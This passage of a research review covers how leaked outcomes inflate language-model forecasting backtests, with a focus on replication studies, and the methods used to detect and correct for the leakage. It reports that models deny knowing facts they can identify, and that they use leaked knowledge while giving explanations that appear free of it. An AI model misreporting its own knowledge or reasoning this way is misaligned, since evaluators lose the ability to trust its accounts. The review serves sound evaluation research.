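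All four kinds of leak could happen with replications. A team might post its plan on a project page in 2024 and add the results in 2026, while the page keeps its original date. The journal's page for the original paper might link to an article about the failed replication. A current list of successful replications could reveal a failure by leaving the study out.

Search rankings can leak an outcome even when every page predates it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high, probably because of the later debate about the origins of Covid-19. Similarly, a search for an obscure psychology topic might put one study first because its failed replication made it famous. Saving copies of web pages before the outcome is known prevents later edits from leaking it, but a current search engine can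 still use later information to rank the saved pages.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues explain another kind of leak with a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that none would be found before 2040.

Some backtests include questions that could have resolved only one way by the time of the test. One set, limited to questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, included questions such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that this flaw gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible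 answer could be verified by the time of the test.

Questions written from news stories can also leak their answers, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from one such set, and it answered about 80% correctly without reading any news.

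Replications can leak their outcomes if the result affects when a study finishes. Suppose 50 of 100 replications will succeed, and teams stop early if the effect is clear but otherwise recruit more participants. If 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures finish by the deadline, 40 of the 60 finished studies will be successes, a base rate of 67% rather than 50%. A forecaster that understood this could improve its score without reading any of the papers. The Center for Open Science left five unfinished replications out of the last round of its contest, which could have had a similar effect, though there is no evidence that it did. Even a test on pending replications has this problem if the organisers score only the studies that finish first.

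### Searching the training data

The most direct way to check for leakage is to search the model's training data for the test questions and answers, but few outsiders can do this. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 developers' main models as of September 2024. Only four had open training data. For another five, the developers had published figures on overlap with the tests they reported results on, or described how they had removed it. Those figures wouldn't cover a new set of replications.

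A search also needs a rule for what counts as a match. To build a set of texts that a model hadn't seen, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) kept only those with fewer than 20% of their 13-token sequences in the training data. This works well for copies, but a paraphrase may share no sequence that long with the original.

### Testing whether a text is too familiar

Without access to the training data, researchers can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has trained on a text. This is called membership inference, and the zlib check on BrainBench was one example. Most methods use the fact that a model tends to assign a text a higher probability if it has trained on it.

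Shi and colleagues tested 18 of these methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, so they could check the methods' answers. They matched texts from inside and outside the training data as closely as they could on date, quality and wording. The best methods had an AUC of 0.68 at separating the two groups. The 15 methods that didn't need labelled examples averaged 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The zlib check, one of the oldest and simplest methods, was among the best.

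The results depended heavily on the kind of text. The table averages the methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Kind of text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.88 |

Even these better methods were no better than guessing on academic papers, where replication results usually appear.

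*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such methods struggle partly because large models train on more data and go through it fewer times, so each text leaves a weaker trace. But Shi and colleagues' average rose from 0.56 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.61 for the largest, so size alone doesn't make detection harder.

A newer method, described in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), may do better in some cases. It focuses on the words that a model predicts wrongly, because a model that never saw the text would often predict the other words correctly too. The paper reports that this separates training texts from others well. But the method needs the model's probability for each word and a second model for comparison, ideally the same model before fine-tuning. Outsiders usually have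 neither for a leading commercial model. The method is also meant for detecting texts used in fine-tuning, whereas a model would probably encounter a replication result in pretraining.

### Mistaking new topics for unseen texts

Some earlier tests of membership inference compared old Wikipedia pages, which a model had probably trained on, with pages written after its cutoff. But newer pages also cover new subjects and use new words. A method can tell the two groups apart by these differences and appear to detect memorisation.

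If a model trained in 2022 assigns lower probability to abstracts from 2026 than to abstracts from 2016, it may have memorised the older ones. The difference could also arise because the newer abstracts discuss chatbots and other subjects that were rare in its training data, so a model trained on none of these abstracts could show the same pattern.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of matching the texts by repeating their tests without it. Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text, by up to 0.42. On academic papers, one method's AUC rose by 0.28 and another's fell by 0.17. A mismatch can therefore hide memorisation or produce false signs of it.

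One safeguard is to train a simple classifier to separate the two groups of texts using only their words. If it succeeds, the groups differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. On the matched texts, its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5, which is chance, for every kind of text.

### Testing for a preferred order

A whole dataset can provide stronger evidence than a single text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the fact that the items in a public dataset appear in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no reason to prefer it. The test works as follows:

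1. Divide the dataset into groups of neighbouring items. Oren and colleagues used 50 groups.
2. Join the items in each group in their published order, and compute the log-probability that the model gives to the resulting text.
3. Shuffle the items within the group about 50 times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract that average from the figure for the published order.
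5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across the groups is above zero.

For group $i$, the difference is

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{mean of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

If the published order has a log-probability of −200 and the shuffled versions average −203, the published order is about 20 times as probable as a typical shuffled one ($e^3 \approx 20$). One group could show this by chance, but if the published order were consistently more probable across 50 groups, that would be strong evidence that the dataset was in the training data.

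Unlike most methods of this kind, the test has a known false-alarm rate, provided the published order is arbitrary. A list of replications in alphabetical order would violate this assumption, because a model might assign higher probability to alphabetical lists in general. Shuffling the list before publishing it solves the problem.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. Their method clearly detected the sets that appeared ten or more times, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. It found little sign of contamination in four public models. Replication sets, even SCORE's, are much smaller, so the method would be less likely to detect them. It also needs log-probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

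### Results learned from a different text

Overlap searches, membership inference and the order test all look for a particular text, but a replication result can reach a model in many forms. For example, a model's training data might include a news story reporting that a well-known study of willpower has failed to replicate, but not the replication paper or the test set. All three methods would find nothing, even though the model had learned the outcome from the story. One sentence in a later review article could leak the result in the same way.

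These methods can also raise false alarms. A test on pending replications would normally include the original claim and perhaps the whole original paper. The model may have memorised that paper word for word, which is legitimate and gives it no knowledge of the replication's result.

### Asking the model what it recalls

Asking the model whether it knows the outcome avoids the problem of matching texts, because the question is about the fact itself. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often deny knowing facts they can identify. The study tested models on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its measure of knowledge excluded economic figures and share prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

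GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of these facts but reported knowing only 38% of the full set. Among facts it reported not knowing, it was right on 75% of those from before its knowledge cutoff. For those from after the cutoff, it was right on 33%, close to the 27% expected from guessing. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then picked the correct figure, $55.51, from four options.

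The denials may be partly accurate, since a model can recognise a number that it couldn't have produced unaided. But a replication forecast usually has only two possible outcomes, success or failure, so even a vague memory of the result is enough to invalidate the forecast.

A "yes" is more informative, at least from GPT-5, which was right on 95% of the facts for which it answered "yes". Two small Qwen models answered "yes" for about 70% of the facts and got only about 37% right. Vivalt's models flagged no memorized results in the papers that had passed the other checks, but because a "no" is less informative, this is only weak evidence that they had memorized none.

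Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date doesn't help much either. With this instruction, GPT-5's claims to know the answer fell from 39% of cases to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

Other researchers test recall by giving a model the name of a dataset and the start of an item, then checking whether it can supply the rest. Shi and colleagues tried this and one other prompt-based method, and both had an average AUC of 0.49.

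### Dating the claims in a forecast

If a model explains its forecast, a tester can check whether the explanation uses information from after the forecast date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, automate this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. The system works out the earliest date on which each claim could have been public, searching the web where necessary.
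3. The forecaster answers again using different subsets of the claims, which shows how much each one influences the forecast.
4. The leakage score is the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast.

If $\phi_i$ is the influence of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a claim from after the forecast date and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

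In one example, the model had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about taking Tesla private. Its explanation contained seven claims. Three described events in August. The other four were leaks, and they accounted for 46% of the influence on the forecast. Three of these leaks concerned a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August but which came on 29 September. The fourth gave the size of Musk's fine, which revealed the answer.

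The researchers applied the method to 2,769 questions. Some had resolved before all three models' cutoffs and the rest after them. The models were told to use only information from before the forecast date.

| Questions and search | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved before cutoff, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Resolved after cutoff, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
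| Resolved before cutoff, date-limited search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Resolved after cutoff, date-limited search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The second row shows that the method rarely raises false alarms. In the last row, the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training, so the leaks must have come almost entirely from the search results. This supports El Lahib and colleagues' finding that date limits don't work reliably. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because measuring the claims' influence can require up to 1,200 extra answers per forecast.

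The main weakness of checking the dates of a model's claims is that a leaked outcome can affect the forecast without appearing in the stated reasons. Suppose a model's training data included the result of a failed replication. The model might cite the original study's small sample and surprising effect, then give a 10% chance of success. Both reasons are true and predate the replication, but someone relying on them alone might have said 35%. Checking dates would find nothing because the leak affected only the probability.

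Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what they could have known before 2023, then compared their performance on questions that had resolved before and after the models' cutoffs. The instruction removed only about half of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. Reasoning models wrote explanations that were free of later information 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger advantage on the earlier questions than the other models did.

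## Measuring how much leakage raises a score

Text-based detectors can sometimes reveal that a model has read an outcome, but they don't measure how much this raised its score. Zhang and Stadie call the increase "inflation" and try to estimate it, so that a tester can correct a backtest instead of discarding it. Most of their tests use forecasts of world events.

### A check that clean models fail

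The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores much better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on questions that resolved after it. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison where leakage should have been impossible. They took ForecastBench market questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff and split them into an earlier and a later half.

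Each forecast's score was how much lower its squared error was than the crowd's. Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) scored significantly better on the earlier half, by between 0.044 and 0.061. Only MiniMax-M3, with a gap of 0.017, passed the standard check. The check would have wrongly flagged the other four for remembering outcomes, since those outcomes came after their training had ended.

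Zhang and Stadie's explanation is recency, a model's legitimate advantage on questions close to its cutoff. Training data that end in December are more informative about the economy in January than about the economy the following summer. The crowd keeps reading the news, so the model falls further behind it over time.

When they limited all five models to the same period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. They infer that the size of the gap depends mainly on the length of the period the questions cover, and that the stated cutoffs were about right. The second inference is weak for older models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its weights can't contain outcomes from this period even if its training data ran later than stated. Some of the original gaps could therefore include a little real leakage.

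The effect of recency also varies between models and questions. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark that tested older models, found no clear advantage on questions near the cutoff. A tester therefore can't correct for recency by subtracting a standard amount.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* uses the standard check, treating higher accuracy and more extreme probabilities on questions from before the cutoff as signs of memorised outcomes. But a model that had learned more about that period without seeing the outcomes would also show both.

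### Why scores alone can't separate recency from leakage

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. At least three explanations fit these scores:

| Explanation | Honest score before cutoff | Inflation | Observed score before cutoff | Observed score after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
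| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Harder early questions and more leakage | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The honest score is what the model would have got using only legitimate information. Zhang and Stadie's proof generalises the table:

1. After the cutoff, the model can't have seen the outcomes in training, so its observed score is its honest score.
2. Before the cutoff, the observed score $m$ equals the honest score $m_0$ minus the inflation $L$.
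3. The tester sees only $m$. For any $L$ between 0 and $1 - m$, an honest score of $m_0 = m + L$ lies between 0 and 1 and produces exactly the same forecasts and outcomes.
4. The data therefore fit every value of $L$ in that range, and adding questions only makes the estimate of $m$ more precise.

In the example, the inflation could be from 0 to 0.85. The top of that range is absurd, since it would require the model, without leakage, to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume that without leakage the model would do no worse than always predicting 0.5, the maximum falls to 0.10. But the model's scores can't confirm that assumption.

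Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had already argued in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that once a model has seen the real values, any forecast it makes could reflect either skill or memory. Zhang and Stadie add recency as a separate source of confusion.

The proof also means that equal scores before and after a cutoff don't show that a test is free of leakage. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's top five predictions included a correct one 74.4% of the time for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones. The paper acknowledges that this small difference puts no limit on the effect of contamination.

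*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* grouped 675 cancer trials by when their results were posted. Claude Opus 5.5's AUC for predicting which trials would run to completion was 0.92 in the oldest group and 0.89 in both newer ones. The scores were steady because the model could have learned the outcomes in every group. All the trials had reached their main completion date before its cutoff, and from the designs alone it could give the exact registry number for 66% of the newest group.

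### How a partial memory improves a score

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast $h$ and the outcome $y$:

$$x = (1-w)h + wy$$

The weight $w$ is the strength of the leak. At $w = 0$ the forecast is honest, and at $w = 1$ the model simply states the outcome. Subtracting $y$ from both sides gives the error:

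$$x - y = (1-w)(h-y)$$

Write $b_0 = (h-y)^2$ for the honest squared error. The leaked forecast's squared error is $(1-w)^2 b_0$, so the leak saves

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose a model without leakage would give a claim a 0.4 chance of replicating, and the claim replicates. With $w = 0.5$, leakage moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that perfect recall would give.

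| Strength of the leak, $w$ | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

How much a leak lowers the Brier score also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If a study has an honest forecast of 0.9 for replicating, a leak with $w = 0.5$ lowers the score by less than 0.01 if the study replicates and by 0.61 if it fails. In a test of 40 claims, one such leaked failure would lower the average score by 0.015. Surprising failures also attract the most coverage, so a model is more likely to have read about them.

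The share of test questions a model has seen is a poor measure of how much leakage raises its score. A model could gain much more from memorizing two surprising results than from memorizing dozens of expected ones.

The formula assumes that leaks always pull forecasts towards the truth, but a mistaken news report could pull them away from it. The formula also depends on the Brier score. If a model reproduces a memorised solution to a programming problem with probability $w$ and otherwise solves it with probability $p_0$, its success rate rises by $w(1-p_0)$. This gain is proportional to $w$, so a partial leak gets no extra reward.

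### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To measure inflation, a tester needs outside information about how the model would have scored without leakage, which a known training cutoff can provide. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, but memorised outcomes should stop abruptly there. The size of any sudden worsening in scores at the cutoff is therefore an estimate of inflation. If the Brier score worsens from 0.15 just before the cutoff to 0.18 just after it, the inflation there is about 0.03.

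This method, called regression discontinuity, needs an accurate cutoff date and many questions dated close to it. It also assumes that nothing else, such as the kinds of questions asked, changes abruptly on that date.

Even then, the jump can underestimate leakage. Some outcomes are nearly settled before the cutoff, as when a replication team has presented its results but not yet published them. There has also been little time for articles about events just before the cutoff to be written and enter the training data. Leakage may therefore be greater on older questions even when the jump is small.

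Estimating leakage on those older questions requires extending the curve of leakage-free scores back past the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems, and the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on which curve they fitted and over what period. They therefore reported only the jump in scores at the cutoff.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

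The other remedy uses a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the target model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The clean model's rise of 0.03 can't come from leakage, so the remaining 0.02 of the target's rise is the estimated inflation:

$$\text{Inflation} = (0.20 - 0.15) - (0.21 - 0.18) = 0.02$$

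The leakage-adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. For a measure where higher is better, the tester would subtract the inflation.

The two models don't need equal skill, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the comparison works only if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount from the earlier questions to the later ones. A weak or very old comparison model may have little recent knowledge to help it on the earlier questions, so its scores stay flat and the target's normal decline looks like leakage.

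Zhang and Stadie estimated that leakage raised Qwen3.5-35B's score by 0.020 when they used GPT-5 for comparison, and by 0.055 when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end in 2021. Neither estimate was significantly above zero.

Some researchers train clean models using only text from before a fixed date. Arunkumar and colleagues gave such models a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Models whose training text predated the outcome still had AUCs of up to 0.64, apparently because they had learned general patterns about dates and periods. They are therefore a better baseline than random guessing. Six of seven ordinary models beat the clean models on the same questions, which suggests that they had memorised some outcomes.

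The gain was harder to detect in actual forecasts of economic growth. Leakage seemed to reduce the error by a few percent, but the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13% or more. The clean models were also small, with about 1.5 billion parameters, so they might be poor comparisons for a recent leading model.

Rewording the questions cannot replace using a clean model. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured leakage on standard tests by comparing original questions with paraphrases. That works when a model has memorised the wording of an answer. But rewording a question about a replication doesn't change the outcome, so a model that knows the result benefits either way. Zhang and Stadie used paraphrases in a more elaborate way, but only to detect leakage, and their method failed a stability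 check they had set in advance when applied to real forecasts.

Xiao and Cheng also found that contamination raised the scores of most public models by similar amounts, leaving the rankings almost unchanged. Leakage in backtests is more likely to change the rankings, because models with different training cutoffs may have seen different outcomes.

### Using recall to locate the leaks

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) look for leakage without a second model. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, and ask whether the company's share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They add the model's probabilities for "up" and "down" to measure how strongly it seems to recall the day. Then they check whether its forecasts from news headlines are more accurate on days it seems to recall more strongly.

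Without seeing any news, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to Kodak's shares rising on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent them soaring. Across the whole sample, an increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the predictive effect of the model's headline forecasts by about a third.

This pattern could arise partly because days with heavy coverage, which a model is more likely to recall, may also have more informative headlines. Gao and colleagues point out that the pattern disappears after the model's cutoff, but measured recall also falls almost to zero after that date, which leaves little variation to test.

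A similar query could help identify suspect claims in a replication test, but it would not turn the difference in accuracy into a corrected Brier score.

### Planting leaks on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by creating a known amount of leakage. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on about 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes. The second copy's documents were the same but omitted the outcomes, so both copies learned about the topics but only the first could learn the outcomes.

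The test used 988 questions that the original model had not already answered confidently and correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. Comparing the two copies gave the inflation directly:

- With no documents about a question, there was no detectable inflation (−0.003).
- One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 16 improved it by about 0.04.
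- With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.063.

The copy without outcomes also outscored the original model, by 0.036 on the topics in its documents. Background knowledge can therefore raise a score as much as a fairly strong leak.

The gains were largest where the clean copy was most wrong, as the pull model predicts. At 64 documents, they ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula's predictions fell within the uncertainty range for seven of ten groups of questions. It overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the language model used less of the leaked information.

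The researchers then checked whether an auditor who didn't know about the documents would have found the leak. They had planted outcomes only for questions that resolved before April 2026, which made that month an artificial cutoff. The leaked copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, and the clean copy's by only 0.012.

However, the 0.052 was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", so the leaked copy became more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, when most answers were "no", but it made the later forecasts worse and so enlarged the jump. A model that had read about many failed replications might similarly become too pessimistic about new ones. A jump can therefore show that leakage has affected the scores while overstating how much it helped.

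These documents came late in training and covered a narrow set of topics, whereas leaked outcomes would usually be scattered among trillions of other words in a real model's training data. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions and answers during pretraining. One copy of an item raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. These results, which come from ordinary test questions, show that repetition matters in pretraining, but they don't measure the effect of recency.

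### What the audit found in released models

Zhang and Stadie tried the jump method on programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination. Judged against newer models, GPT-4o's success rate was about 9 percentage points too high just before its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points too high just before its April 2024 cutoff. Tests at other models' cutoff dates found no significant jumps.

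On forecasting questions, they looked for jumps at four models' own cutoffs, then compared five models with GPT-5 on either side of July 2025. They also calculated the smallest effect that each test could reliably detect:

| Model | Boundary | Estimated inflation | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
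| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | July 2025 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | July 2025 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | July 2025 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | July 2025 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | July 2025 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

The smallest detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error. A result has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond that will reach significance 80% of the time.

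None of the nine estimates was significantly positive, but this is weak evidence that the models were free of leakage. Planting 16 documents per question had inflated scores by about 0.04, which is less than any of these tests could reliably detect. For Qwen3.5, whose developer gives only 2026 as its cutoff, July 2025 was probably well inside the training period, and equal leakage on both sides of that date would have cancelled out.

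The estimates for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative. GPT-5's scores may have declined faster than theirs, which would hide real leakage. Zhang and Stadie checked the trends on later questions, whose answers could not have leaked to GPT-5 or the model compared with it. For DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, they couldn't rule out a difference in trends large enough to hide score inflation of 0.05.

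### The signature for GPT-5.5

Zhang and Stadie did find a drop in GPT-5.5's advantage when they instead compared its backtest with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The archive, ForecastBench, keeps forecasts that models made before the events happened, so they can't contain leaked outcomes. The advantage dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at 1 December 2025, the knowledge cutoff listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page.

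The earlier test may have missed this because its comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, had January 2026 cutoffs. They could have learned the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, in which case subtracting their scores would have removed part of the leak's effect.

Zhang and Stadie also tested other cutoff dates. If the real change came on 1 December, testing for it 30 days later should have given a jump of 0.036, and they found 0.037. Testing 60 days later should have given 0.007, and they found 0.005. Testing 60 days earlier should have given 0.042, but they found −0.017, with only 18 questions before that date.

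The method can find a significant jump where there is no leakage. It found one of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, when no cutoff should have mattered, and jumps at other such dates reached 0.048 in size. The GPT-5.5 jump is larger than all of these, so some leakage is likely. But it is based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it, and the planted-leak experiment shows that a jump can be twice the actual gain.

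Half of the estimated 0.078 would still be more than double the 0.017 gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in March 2026. A backtest could therefore rank a model above better forecasters. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, so subtracting it from every GPT-5.5 result would be wrong.

### What a few dozen replications would require

Replication projects produce too few outcomes for most of this. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' squared errors on a claim, the smallest detectable effect is roughly

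$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{before}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{after}}}}$$

The intervals in GPT-5.5's tests imply a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.12 to 0.17. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and 20 replications on each side of the cutoff, the smallest detectable effect is 0.13, which is more than half the difference between a perfect score and the score for always answering 0.5. Detecting inflation of 0.05 would take about 140 replications on each side, or 280 in total, slightly more than the 274 claims that SCORE replicated.

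Small tests are unreliable even for simpler questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calculates that in a 50-question tournament, a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time when their scores differed by 6.5%.

Another problem is that SCORE published all its results together, whereas world events resolve every day. A tester looking for a jump at a model's cutoff would have no steady flow of outcomes on either side of it. Comparing SCORE with a later project would mix the effect of the cutoff with differences in field, study design and base rate. But recency may matter less here, because most of what a forecaster needs to know about a ten-year-old psychology study changes slowly.

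In the comparison of cancer trials, Claude Opus 5.5 has a later training cutoff than GPT-5.5, so memorisation should have made its lead largest on trials that only it could have seen. Instead, it led by 0.01 in AUC on 93 such trials and by 0.24 on 43 that neither model could have seen. However, only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, and the uncertainty range for the larger lead runs from 0.06 to 0.44.

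A closely matched model that had not seen the replication results would help most. If a developer trained two copies of a model, one with the results and one without, their scores could be compared on each claim. With 40 claims, all leaked to one copy, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.13 to about 0.07. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. They would have to choose an older model from the same family that is nearly as recent, and check that the two score similarly on claims neither has seen.

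The tester should choose claims that looked uncertain beforehand, using a human survey or a rule based on the original p-value. Leakage should help most on claims the clean model got badly wrong, but looking only at those would overstate its effect, because a second clean model would also tend to do better on them just by making different mistakes.

Comparing the model with an older related model still requires a set of replications that neither could have seen. If a team can collect enough of those, it can score the model on them directly, without having to subtract any inflation caused by leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend forecasts of future outcomes for the same reason, when it is feasible to wait for the results.

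## Whether accurate forecasts show scientific judgement

A pending replication has no outcome to leak, but a forecaster could still predict the outcome well without assessing the study. A simple program has done this. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reports the program's forecasts for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, which were registered before anyone had run the replications. The program was right about 15 of them (71%).

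### Forecasts from simple features

The program was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. One tree might check whether a study's sample was below a certain size, then whether the finding was an interaction, and base its forecast on both results. Altmejd and colleagues trained the program on 131 replications from four projects in psychology and economics. Its inputs included the original sample size, effect size and p-value, the number of authors, the length of the paper and how the participants were paid, but not the text of the papers.

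In tests on replications held back from training, the program was right about 70% of the time and had an AUC of 0.77. Always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. The three most useful inputs were the original p-value, the effect size and a measure of statistical power calculated from them, all of which contain largely the same information. The type of effect also helped, since only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects.

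People predicted the 21 new experiments better than the program did. The program's probabilities were off by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.30 for a prediction market, so the traders may have noticed things that the program's features didn't include.

Much of a forecast's accuracy can come from the original study's p-value alone. Suppose one in five tested effects is real, the rest are zero, and the original studies had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A result with p = 0.05 then has about a 37% chance of being real, and one with p = 0.001 has a 96% chance. Replications of the same size would succeed about 32% and 77% of the time, respectively.

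Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, make this calculation with a full range of effect sizes, which they estimate separately for each field. In experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, and one with p = 0.01 has a 40% chance. In a backtest on three replication projects, their forecasts had a lower squared error than the prediction markets.

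### Forecasts from the wording

Other programs predict replication from a paper's text. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, reported accuracies between 65% and 78% for one such program, and found that the text was more useful than the reported statistics. Lee (2026) reports in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that Yang and colleagues trained the program on 96 psychology studies and tested it on 317 other replications.

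Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, studied 299 replications, of which 42% succeeded. A model using features of the paper, its authors and the replication had an AUC of 0.696, one using only the study's wording had 0.703, and one using both had 0.725. Studies that replicated tended to have more detailed and confident descriptions, while those that failed tended to have vaguer and more positive ones. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors' wording reflects how much they trust their own results.

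*Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) re-ran a later text model from Yang's group and found 37 duplicates among its 388 training papers, so the same paper could have been in both the training and test data. Removing the duplicates and improving the method gave an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 originally reported, so the duplicates don't explain the model's accuracy. But its forecasts were correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns.

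If authors knew that a funder used a model to predict replicability from a paper's text, they could improve their scores by editing their prose without changing the experiment, as AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* points out. The article also warns that style differs between fields, so a model trained on one field may not work in another.

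SCORE's results give reason to doubt that these earlier successes extend far. Its three automated systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't, and the Center for Open Science advises some caution about the earlier evidence. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines SCORE's measures, reports that repeatability had a median correlation of only 0.08 with other possible signs of credibility. Simple cues may therefore predict less well across the social sciences than they did in the earlier samples, which came mostly from psychology.

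### What a model adds to the cues

A good score can still be meaningful even if a simple rule could also earn one, because competent readers look at the p-value, the sample size and the type of effect too. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) analysed the reasons people gave in the repliCATS workshop, where groups judged 84% of claims correctly. The more accurate participants mentioned effect size more often and tended to consider a wider range of reasons. These patterns are tentative because there were only 25 participants.

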